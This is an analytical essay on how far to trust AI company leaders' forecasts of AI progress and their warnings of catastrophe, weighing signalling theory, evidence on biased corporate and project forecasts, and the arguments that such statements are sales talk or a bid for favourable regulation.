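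Concern for reputation also distorts what experts say. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) models experts who want to appear well informed. They can credibly convey the direction of their information but not its strength, and they can send at most two distinct messages. Listeners learn only slowly how able each expert is. If AI leaders care about looking perceptive, the difference between one who says 2027 and one who says 2029 may be less informative than it looks.

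### Costly acts and checkable facts

In cheap talk, the sender's payoff does not depend on the message (Sobel, *Cheap Talk*, lecture slides, 2007). It does in models named after Michael Spence, who published an analysis of job-market signals in 1973. Suppose a company can sign a contract for $10 billion of electricity that it cannot resell. The power will earn it $15 billion if the capability comes soon and $2 billion otherwise. If signing convinces investors, the company gains another $5 billion either way. A company that expects the capability soon therefore expects to gain $10 billion by signing, while one that doesn't expects to lose $3 billion, so only the first will sign.

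An expensive commitment is evidence that a company believes its forecast only if a company that disbelieved the forecast would lose much more by making it. Suppose a company that expects no early breakthrough would lose $8 billion by signing a contract. If convincing investors were worth $9 billion, it would sign anyway and make $1 billion. AI spending is an imperfect signal because much of the money belongs to shareholders and lenders, and the executive who makes the forecast may lose little of it. Even a perfect signal would reveal only what the company believes, and that belief can be wrong.

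A company can hide facts that outsiders can check, but it cannot falsify them. Suppose each AI laboratory privately knows its score on a test, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If customers assume that a silent laboratory has an average score of 50, every laboratory above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and this continues until only the worst has any reason to stay silent. Milgrom (1979), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Grossman (1981) developed this argument. It implies that buyers should expect anything a seller withholds to be unfavourable.

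The argument that silence implies a bad result requires listeners to know that the company has the result, to agree on what counts as good, and to know that publishing would not harm the company. Outsiders often don't know which tests an AI company has run. Publishing can expose trade secrets, and a high score at hacking may please a customer but alarm a regulator. People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders chose to disclose favourable information and withhold unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of the silence.

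Checkable facts also change the two-audience result. According to *Lobbying with two audiences*, mutual discipline disappears, and a sender may reveal everything to each audience in private while staying silent in public. This can happen when any public proof would please one audience and annoy the other, so silence no longer looks like an admission.

Sales pitches usually mix these kinds of evidence. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) begins with a share offering at which a firm's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. An investor can rely on the audited figures, has to discount the forecast, and should ask which demonstrations the officers left out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and checkable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. AI forecasts that name a date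 fall somewhere between them. Readers couldn't check a claim about 2026 when a company made it in 2024, but they can in 2027 if the wording was clear enough.

### Three sources of error that look alike

All these models concern deliberately slanted forecasts. A predicted date can also be too early because the speaker is sincerely optimistic, or because the people who become leaders of AI companies are the ones who expected AI soon.

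This selection can produce large errors even when everyone is honest and reasons well. Suppose a capability will arrive in 2035. A thousand researchers estimate the date honestly, and their errors fall early as often as late, with a standard deviation of five years. If only the tenth with the earliest estimates care enough to found or run AI companies, those leaders will on average expect the capability in 2026. They reason no worse than the tenth with the latest estimates, who on average expect it in 2044. But if the people with early estimates have them because they noticed something real, the same process puts the best-informed people in charge.

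The cause of an error affects how much a listener can learn from the forecast. If a sincere optimist always predicts dates about two years too early, a listener who knows this can add two years. Someone who deliberately shades a forecast and expects that correction will move the date another two years earlier, which is why exact dates stopped being informative in the cheap-talk example. The threat of a lawsuit may discourage deliberate shading but has little effect on a sincere optimist. When the error comes from selection, a listener can ask people who know the same things but didn't stake their careers on an early date.

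If leaders are shading their forecasts, the shading should vary with the audience and stop when the motive does. Sincere optimism should show up equally in their private messages and in what they do with their own money. If selection is at work, they probably held their views before they had anything to sell. These tests don't always give a clear answer. For example, Redwood Research had the impression that few people at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark expected powerful AI as early as the official forecast, which fits both shading and selection. The causes can also combine, since someone who repeats a convenient date for long enough may come to believe it.

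### Managers' earnings forecasts

Corporate earnings forecasts are a good place to look for bias because firms report the actual figure within months. Rogers and Stocken collected 955 forecasts of annual earnings per share issued by 600 American-listed firms from 1996 to 2000, on average 191 days before the end of the financial year. They subtracted each firm's reported earnings from its forecast and divided the difference by its share price. They also estimated how hard each firm's earnings were to predict, using measures such as disagreement among analysts, because investors find it harder to detect bias when even an honest forecast could easily be wrong.

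Motive and difficulty together predicted the errors. Where earnings were hard to predict, managers of financially distressed firms, who need to persuade investors to keep them on, were more optimistic than managers of healthy firms (t = 8.98). In industries dominated by a few firms, where high profits might attract new competitors, managers were more pessimistic (t = −3.30). The t-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to arise by chance. Forecasts made further ahead were also more optimistic.

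The pessimism in concentrated industries is strong evidence that managers shade their forecasts, since neither sincere optimism nor the selection of optimists would produce it. The result for distressed firms is less clear, because a struggling firm in an unpredictable business may meet more bad surprises, or its managers may be hoping for the best. In the version published in 2005, Rogers and Stocken also examined incentives from litigation and insider trading, and again found that managers' willingness to misrepresent varied with how well investors could detect it.

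Investors allowed for only some of the bias. They immediately discounted good news that was predictably too optimistic. They took bad news at face value, although it was about as biased, with average errors of 1.8 percent of the share price, compared with 1.5 percent for good news. Share prices corrected over the next 30 trading days. A manager who has to admit that profits will fall can still understate the fall, so a statement against interest may be right about the direction but too optimistic about the size. For example, an AI leader who concedes a one-year delay may privately expect a three-year delay.

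In Rogers and Stocken's study, a firm's previous forecast error did not significantly predict its next one, though more than a third of the sample had no earlier error available. This is a reason not to judge a forecaster by the accuracy of a single forecast.

AI forecasts look further ahead than these earnings forecasts and are about something harder to predict. In this sample, forecasts were more optimistic the further ahead they looked, and the motives of distressed and dominant firms showed more clearly when earnings were hard to predict. But a manager six months from the published accounts knows far more about the outcome than an AI leader knows about 2030, so a larger share of an AI forecast's error may be honest. Legal risk also matters. Rogers and Stocken did not test whether managers bias their forecasts before raising capital, because earlier research had found forecasts unbiased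 in those circumstances, when the threat of lawsuits is severe.

### Large projects

Forecasts for railways, bridges and roads resemble AI forecasts in that their promoters need approval and money long before anyone sees the result. Bent Flyvbjerg argues that decision-makers receive highly misleading figures on the costs and benefits of such projects, mainly because of optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared each project's final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimates by an average of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads, and nearly nine in ten projects overran.

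If forecasting errors were honest mistakes, they should be too high about as often as too low, and they should shrink with experience. An article in Access Magazine (2016) reports that planners' estimates had not improved in eighty years, which led Flyvbjerg to reject poor data and over-optimism as explanations and conclude that planners were lying. The article also offers another explanation, that planners become convinced a tunnel or runway is the right answer and then subconsciously arrive at figures that support it. This bias would also persist for eighty years, because people who are sure of a project don't feel they have anything to learn from the last one.

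Selection can cause overruns even when every estimate is honest. If ten cities obtain honest estimates for a tunnel and only the three with the lowest estimates go ahead, those three will tend to overrun, because a low estimate is more likely than a high one to have left something out. You therefore can't tell from the size of the overruns how many planners lied. Flyvbjerg expects deception to account for a larger share of overruns as the political stakes rise, and has charted this, but the Sightline Institute describes the chart as more illustrative than scientific.

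The need for approval filters AI forecasts less than tunnel forecasts, since a chief executive can publish a date without anyone's permission. But investors choose among companies much as governments choose among projects, and a founder who promised results in 2045 would have had trouble raising money in 2023. The companies that can afford to build the largest models may therefore be led by people who predict early dates, even if all of them are sincere.

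## The view that the forecasts are sales talk

Some academics and critics think the companies make these forecasts only because they need money. If they are right, anyone who wants to know when AI will reach some ability can ignore the forecasts.

### The critics' case

In *Startups and academics clash*, Barfield (2025) reported for the news agency AFP that many AI researchers regarded talk of imminent AGI as "marketing spin". Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt said the companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He saw company leaders' warnings about AI's dangers as part of the same effort, and paraphrased them as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI is central to the companies' "sales pitch for investment".

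The linguist Emily Bender thinks the sales talk began with the name of the field. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) traces the term to a 1955 grant proposal, for which John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a label that would tie together diverse problems and appeal to a funder. Bender calls today's chatbots a "parlor trick". They produce fluent text, people imagine a mind behind it, and salespeople use that impression to sell other products called AI. Private investment in AI reached a record of about $151 billion in 2024.

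Critics apply the argument to frightening forecasts too. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney's *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026) describes people who fear AI and people who promote it as "two sides of the same coin", since both believe that powerful AI is inevitable. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that a technology able to destroy everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment.

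Belsunces Gonçalves's paper on deep hype gives the fullest theoretical version of this view. It lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Because of these uncertainties, AGI can seem close enough to justify investing now while remaining too distant for anyone to call the promise broken. The paper adds that venture capitalists, who look for a few enormous successes, openly encourage founders to overpromise.

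Put together, the argument runs:

1. The speakers gain when people believe that powerful AI is close.
2. Their claims are too vague for anyone to refute.
3. They pay no penalty when a date passes without the promised event.
4. So the forecasts show how much money the companies need, and tell us nothing about AI.

### Who gains

Company leaders usually do gain from early dates, as their dealings with investors and recruits show. But people outside the companies have predicted early dates too. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who weren't raising billions for data centres, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Their scenario was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised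 this to about 75 percent.

Company talk may have influenced these forecasters, and a dramatic scenario may attract readers. But sceptics also sell books and newsletters, and that is not a reason to dismiss their arguments.

Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told AFP that academics and company leaders may disagree simply because people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies using them.

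### Claims too vague to refute

The critics are right that many statements about AGI are too vague to refute. The AI Now Institute complains of an "endemic lack of clarity" about the definition and the dates, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how much room for interpretation the definition left. But companies also make narrower claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, marks four predictions as missed, including Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Some of these verdicts are disputable, but a forecast that critics can mark as missed wasn't too vague to refute.

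Critics sometimes overstate what the companies claimed. The AI Now Institute wrote that AI firms "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", and cited an essay Altman published in January 2025. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, Altman asserted that month that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and that agents would soon enter the workforce, neither of which gives a date for AGI.

### The price of a missed date

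Funders have punished AI researchers for overpromising. Bender describes how the American and British governments cut research money after critical reports in 1966 and 1973 found great enthusiasm and weak results. But these "AI winters" came years after the promises and hurt the whole field, including people who had promised nothing, so an individual researcher had little reason to be careful.

Markets can react faster. Fortune (2025) counted the disappointment over GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, among the signs that AI shares might be in a bubble. The damage didn't last, at least for the leading companies. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. Anthropic also raised $65 billion that year, even though its chief executive's deadline for AI writing 90 percent of code had passed amid a dispute.

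So the critics are mostly right that companies lose little when they miss a forecast date. But the most likely reason is that investors were looking at sales, and if sales are what attract investors, a bold forecast brings in less money than the critics assume.

### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

Even if all three premises were true, the forecasts could still carry information. They would carry none only if a company were just as likely to say "soon" when a capability is far away as when it is close.

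The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how many times more likely a company is to make a statement if the thing it predicts is coming than if it is not. A listener multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose a reader gives a capability a 20 percent chance of arriving within two years, or odds of 1 to 4, and a company then announces that it will arrive in that time.

| Chance the company says "soon" if it is coming | Chance it says "soon" if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
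|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 18% | 5 | 56% |

The sales-talk view holds only if the top row of the table applies. In the middle row, the company still raises a false alarm in almost half the cases where it could, but the reader learns something. Showing that a speaker has a motive doesn't establish which row applies.

Several leading critics also accept that people in the industry mean what they say. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might cause human extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Seymour doesn't doubt that both believe it "in good faith". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the extinction scenario absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he welcomed Coxon's posts for showing how people at OpenAI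 and Anthropic think. Bender and her co-writers say that a subculture in the industry "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger runs a company, so this is weaker evidence about chief executives. Still, it suggests that "sales talk" often describes a forecast's effect better than the motive behind it.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Sociologists of technology have long studied the effects of forecasts without first asking whether they are true. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that once enough people expect a technology, firms and researchers treat the promise as a requirement they have to meet. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, proposed studying how people use talk about the future to raise money and coordinate their work, instead of trying to predict the future. Borup, Brown and colleagues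 (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, helped to establish this work as a field. Researchers in the field call expectations "performative", meaning that a picture of the future leads people to act, for example by investing, in ways that help bring it about (Nerlich 2017). A 1945 article by the engineer Vannevar Bush seems to predict the internet partly because it inspired the people who built it, according to the blog post *Sociology of Expectations*.

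In AI, a forecast attracts money that buys computing power, which makes models more capable and the next forecast more believable. This makes it harder to tell whether a forecaster foresaw an outcome or helped cause it. Suppose a capability has a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2028 with ordinary funding, and a 60 percent chance if a famous founder's prediction brings in another $100 billion. A founder who is good at raising money but knows nothing special about AI will be right about 60 percent of such predictions. Anyone who compares that record with the original 30 percent will wrongly credit the founder with insight into AI. A miss should count more heavily against the founder, because the extra money had made success more likely.

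An official who only needs to know whether the capability is coming should use the 60 percent, whatever produced it. The cause matters more when the official is deciding whether to trust the same founder about something that money can't easily buy.

Strong belief and ample funding don't guarantee that a forecast will come true. Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. In the early 1990s, new genetic techniques convinced many of them that pig hearts and kidneys were only a few years away, and one British company expected clinical trials in 1996. The expectation even affected oversight. A regulator recalled that the official committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone was thinking about whole organs and not about cells for the brain. Researchers then overcame the first form of immune rejection,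 only to find others. A decade later, most of those interviewed thought the early hopes had been naive. The AI Now Institute also cites the American government's Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which spent a billion dollars on ambitious AI and failed to meet its own goals.

Someone who predicted in 2020 that more computing power would produce much better models was therefore right about something that could have been false. Companies can also do more to make some forecasts come true than others. Anthropic can raise the share of its own code that AI writes by telling its engineers to use Claude, but it has no such influence over whether a mathematical proof is correct.

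Brown and Michael also offer an explanation for overconfidence that doesn't involve lying. People who do the laboratory work tend to be less certain than people who use its results, because they see how often things go wrong. A scientist who founds a company has both roles, and can be cautious with colleagues and confident with investors without feeling a contradiction. They add that the founder gains immediately when the share price rises, while a later failure usually hurts investors, patients and policymakers.

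Some critics have built on this approach and stopped arguing about accuracy. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) say in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype is a problem "not because it misdescribes AI" but because it concentrates power and money in the industry. Blix and Glimmer, who also oppose the industry, write in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that treating AI as hype or a con is "dangerously inadequate." A string of successful forecasts wouldn't refute this version of the critique, but officials also can't use the critique to decide which dates to plan for.

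### The sceptics' own forecasts

Some critics did argue about accuracy, and their claims can now be checked too. Widder and Hicks, in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, described the claim that generative AI was inevitable as something from "a few short months ago". Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, said that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the premise that scale alone would produce AGI, which he called "unlikely to succeed". He may still be right about scale alone, since much of the later progress came from new training methods and from letting models work longer on a problem. But readers who took his argument as a sign that progress would stall were wrong.

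Mathematics is the clearest case. The AI Now Institute dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, as a poor proxy for what the companies were promising. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that models reached 94 percent on FrontierMath by September 2026. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of open problems, which had no known answers. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted this kind of advance in July 2025, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

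Critics also relied on a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, of whom 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Events haven't refuted that view, but it is little evidence about when AGI will arrive, because someone could hold it and still expect new methods to produce AGI by 2030.

### How to tell whether it is only sales talk

If the forecasts respond only to the need for money, the predicted dates should move closer before a company raises funds and further away afterwards. Forecasts made to win favourable rules would instead follow the political calendar, and sincere ones would change when leaders saw new results. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles", but doesn't compare the timing of forecast changes with that of funding rounds. The comparison would be difficult, because if a company raises money every year,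 any change in its forecasts will fall within six months of a funding round.

If the forecasts were purely sales talk, they should also keep AGI about the same distance away, close enough to excite investors but too far off to test. Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI fits this pattern, since it was about as far off in January 2026 as in October 2024. Shane Legg's forecast doesn't, because it started with a date 17 years away, a long wait for investors, and kept that date as it got closer. Belsunces Gonçalves records that in 2011 Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In 2025 Legg still gave the same odds for the same year.

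Accurate forecasts can still be sales talk. Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, while most other forecasters expected too little progress. But when progress is fast, someone who always says "soon" will often be right. The evidence against the sales-talk view would be stronger if leaders had also correctly predicted which abilities would take longer, especially abilities their companies were trying to sell.

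## The view that warnings are a bid for favourable regulation

When an AI company asks for the government to be able to block its products, the need for money doesn't easily explain the request. Some critics see such requests, and the frightening forecasts that accompany them, as attempts at regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. On this view, company leaders warn of catastrophe because frightened legislators will pass laws that favour the companies already in the lead.

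### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation because it protects them from competition. Investors and open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download, applied the idea to AI in 2023, after Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the case in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, with an old story about the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors. He compared people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel to the bootleggers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation against Altman,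 Hassabis and Amodei that autumn. Both critics had something to lose from licensing, since Andreessen's firm invested in start-ups and Meta gave its models away.

The argument returned in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. Jensen Huang of Nvidia then told CBS there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He said he didn't know the motives of the people spreading such fears, but suggested one: "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Huang has also suggested that some of the talk of doom is meant to win business for cybersecurity firms. *Enough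 predictions* (Scribner, 2026) gives examples of these accusations.

Amodei published a plan for legislation on 30 November, and David Sacks called it "regulatory capture". Sacks is a venture investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still helps lead the president's council on science and technology. He wrote that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but don't work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

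Some people who want strict regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

### Why rules can favour large firms

Testing a model, hiring an auditor and guarding against spies cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose these duties cost $50 million a year.

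| Company's yearly AI revenue | Share that compliance would take |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 250% |
| $500 million | 10% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% |

The smallest company would have to close or stay out of the market. The custom models Sacks mentions make the difference larger. A company that sells one family of models pays for one set of tests, while a thousand businesses that each adapt a small model might have to pay for a thousand sets.

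Licensing also causes delay. A start-up with $120 million that spends $10 million a month will use up half its money during a six-month wait for approval. An established rival can keep selling last year's model in the meantime. The regulator will probably also take advice on its tests from companies that already build such models, because few other people know how to build them.

### What the companies asked for

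Whether this argument applies to the 2026 proposals depends on whom they would cover. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, proposes independent evaluation of the most powerful models and government power to block dangerous ones, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

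A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $300 million on research would therefore be exempt, however large its model. Nearly all the businesses Sacks was worried about would also be exempt if the November plan keeps these thresholds. Anthropic and its richest rivals would pay. A company whose revenue has just passed $500 million would still face a barrier, because in the example above it would give up a share of its revenue a hundred times larger than a company earning $50 billion would.

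Exempting small firms may not be the safest policy. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones people can download and change. Someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe might want to regulate more firms than Anthropic proposed, so a proposal with no exemption wouldn't prove that a company wanted to shut out rivals.

The critics have better evidence in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October and that Politico obtained. Anthropic's June framework would let the government block a model that posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The word "imminently" might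 exclude a model that made biological weapons much easier to build but that nobody was yet known to be misusing. The draft also included federal preemption, meaning that the national law would override state laws. In June, Anthropic had opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was, and that business interests seemed to have taken priority over safety. Other safety advocates were also angry, and Anthropic promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

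This would be a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes. A company trying to crush start-ups wants heavy rules, but the draft would suit a company trying to protect itself by replacing several strict state rules with one light national rule. The draft may also have been a compromise that Anthropic thought a Republican Congress could pass, since sincere campaigners often settle for less than they want. But Anthropic was asking for less in private than it had in public, which is a reason to read its bills as closely as its essays.

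### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

Huang's remark about existing laws applies most directly to competition law. Amodei wrote in September that companies should coordinate to limit the pace of progress, and that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He added that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

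AI companies acting as a cartel could also want a coordinated slowdown. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year on training models, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut their spending to $12 billion, each would save $8 billion and neither would lose customers, but the public would wait longer for better models. The companies would save the same amount whether they slowed down for safety or for profit.

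According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks answered that the two companies should simply agree not to build superintelligence. He said they should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. Such a process could benefit a company, which might avoid paying for harm done by a model the government had approved. In its June summary, Anthropic proposes fines and blocking powers but does not mention replacing liability.

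A lawsuit soon made Sacks's advice look riskier. On 18 September, less than a week after he gave it, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The lawsuit shows that Amodei had a real reason to ask for legal protection, since private plaintiffs who win American antitrust cases can collect triple damages. It doesn't show that the companies broke the law, because anyone can file a weak lawsuit.

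The lawsuit is weak evidence of why the leaders spoke in September, because they may not have expected it. Their later statements are more informative. On 30 November Amodei asked for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They all knew by then that such statements could bring them to court. Amodei's plan probably carried less risk, though, because American courts generally protect companies that ask the government for a law, even when rivals ask together.

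### What else the warnings have cost

*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers in both parties were losing patience with AI leaders. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". Curi also reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, was developing an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI.

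Only part of this was a result of the warnings. Officials were also angry that Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete. Some Democrats mainly objected to how close technology leaders had become to Trump. Still, Congress had passed no new law in response to the warnings by early December, so if they were meant to win favourable rules, they had not yet worked.

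Investors didn't seem to mind Amodei's November plan. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. Anthropic had sold shares to the public that month at $83 each, for a valuation of $1.3 trillion. If that valuation used the $83 price, the 8 percent rise was worth roughly $115 billion, far more than the lawsuit is likely to cost. One morning's trading doesn't show why investors were buying, and Anthropic announced a major result in cryptography the same day. But it is hard to argue that calling for a slowdown was a great financial sacrifice.

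### The replies

Amodei answered the charge of "doom marketing" in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview that was mainly about his warnings on jobs. According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), he said he talked about possible solutions in every interview, and blamed three-second clips on social media for making the warnings look like a stunt. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, he also rejected the idea that AI needs "better marketing". He wrote that people worry because they can see that the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them.

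This is a reasonable answer to the charge of seeking attention, but it doesn't answer the charge of capture. Someone who wanted favourable rules would also talk about solutions in every interview, because they would present those rules as the solution. Amodei's account of Anthropic's past lobbying is more useful. He says that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought detailed laws would probably target the wrong risks, so in 2025 it supported laws that only required developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Such laws don't create much of a barrier for anyone.

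The wider industry also passed up a chance to raise barriers to competition. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, Amodei had mixed feelings, and the governor vetoed it. The richest companies can most easily afford the fixed costs of regulation, so Andreessen's argument would lead us to expect their leaders to stress the risk of extinction. In 2023 and 2024 the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia mostly played it down. The contrast has since weakened, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said in late 2026 that there was "no path forward without regulation".

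Many people who warn about AI have no company to protect, and some of them want much stricter rules than the companies do. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, welcomed Amodei's November plan as a step in the right direction but thought companies should pause AI research as soon as possible (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023, puts the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10 to 20 percent, though he calls such estimates a "wild guess".

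These outsiders show that AI companies didn't invent the fear, but not that company leaders share it. Sincere people can support the same law as people who stand to profit from it, as in the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers.

### The critics' own interests

Having a motive is no more reason to doubt Amodei than to doubt Huang, whose company, Nvidia, gains when laboratories train larger models sooner. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026. If every laboratory did the same, Nvidia might sell fewer chips.

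Huang's statements also changed within a short time. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang had recently declined to call AI fears a hoax when Trump phoned him on stage at a conference, and had also said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. By 18 September he was saying the industry should go as fast as it could. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Huang still told CBS that companies must not compromise safety, but his earlier remark about pausing or pacing comes close to what Amodei had asked for.

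Huang objected that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science", and Hinton more or less agrees. An estimate of zero needs evidence too, arguably more, because it leaves no room for error. Huang's figure also covers a much shorter period than many of the warnings. A 10 percent risk of extinction spread evenly over a decade would be only about 4 percent by the end of 2030.

Sacks invests in start-ups and served an administration that opposed new regulation, so he had reasons to describe the plan as an attack on small firms. He also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). That claim needs evidence of coordination, such as messages between Coxon and the company, not just evidence of who benefited. Sacks's point about fixed costs is sound economics whatever his motives, and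 the June thresholds address most of that concern.

### Telling capture from concern

A company that rejects Sacks's suggestion to slow down without asking for anything in return may still be sincere about the danger. Suppose slowing down alone would cost it $10 billion in lost customers and barely reduce the danger, while slowing down alongside its competitors would cost it $2 billion and reduce the danger a lot. If the company were willing to pay $5 billion for a safer world, it would do little by itself and ask for a law requiring all of them to slow down.

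Anthropic committed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which is at most about a quarter of the wait it wants the law to require. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that the inadequacy of the offer left him nearly speechless. Such a small voluntary step could come from a company that fears losing to rivals or from one that wants credit for restraint while giving up little. A longer wait, while competitors are free to go faster, would be harder to explain as self-interest.

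The bills that Anthropic supports may be more revealing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the revised FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, sets a federal minimum that states may exceed. A company that mainly wanted protection from state laws would oppose that minimum or try to make it a maximum, while one that mainly feared catastrophe would accept it, even if state laws then cost the company more than its rivals.

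If companies issue warnings to win favourable regulation, the warnings should also fade once the companies have the rules they want. Leaders who fear what they are building would keep warning after Congress had given them an antitrust waiver and overridden state laws, and would ask for tighter rules when they found new dangers in their own tests.

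## The view that company leaders say what they believe and know more than outsiders

The simplest explanation for the forecasts is that company leaders believe them because they have seen things that outsiders haven't. People who defend the forecasts this way often fail to distinguish between the claims that the leaders are sincere, that they are well informed, and that they are unbiased. Leaders can be sincere and well informed but still biased, just as a surgeon can honestly recommend an operation and know far more about it than the patient does, yet recommend it too often.

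### What they said before they had companies to fund

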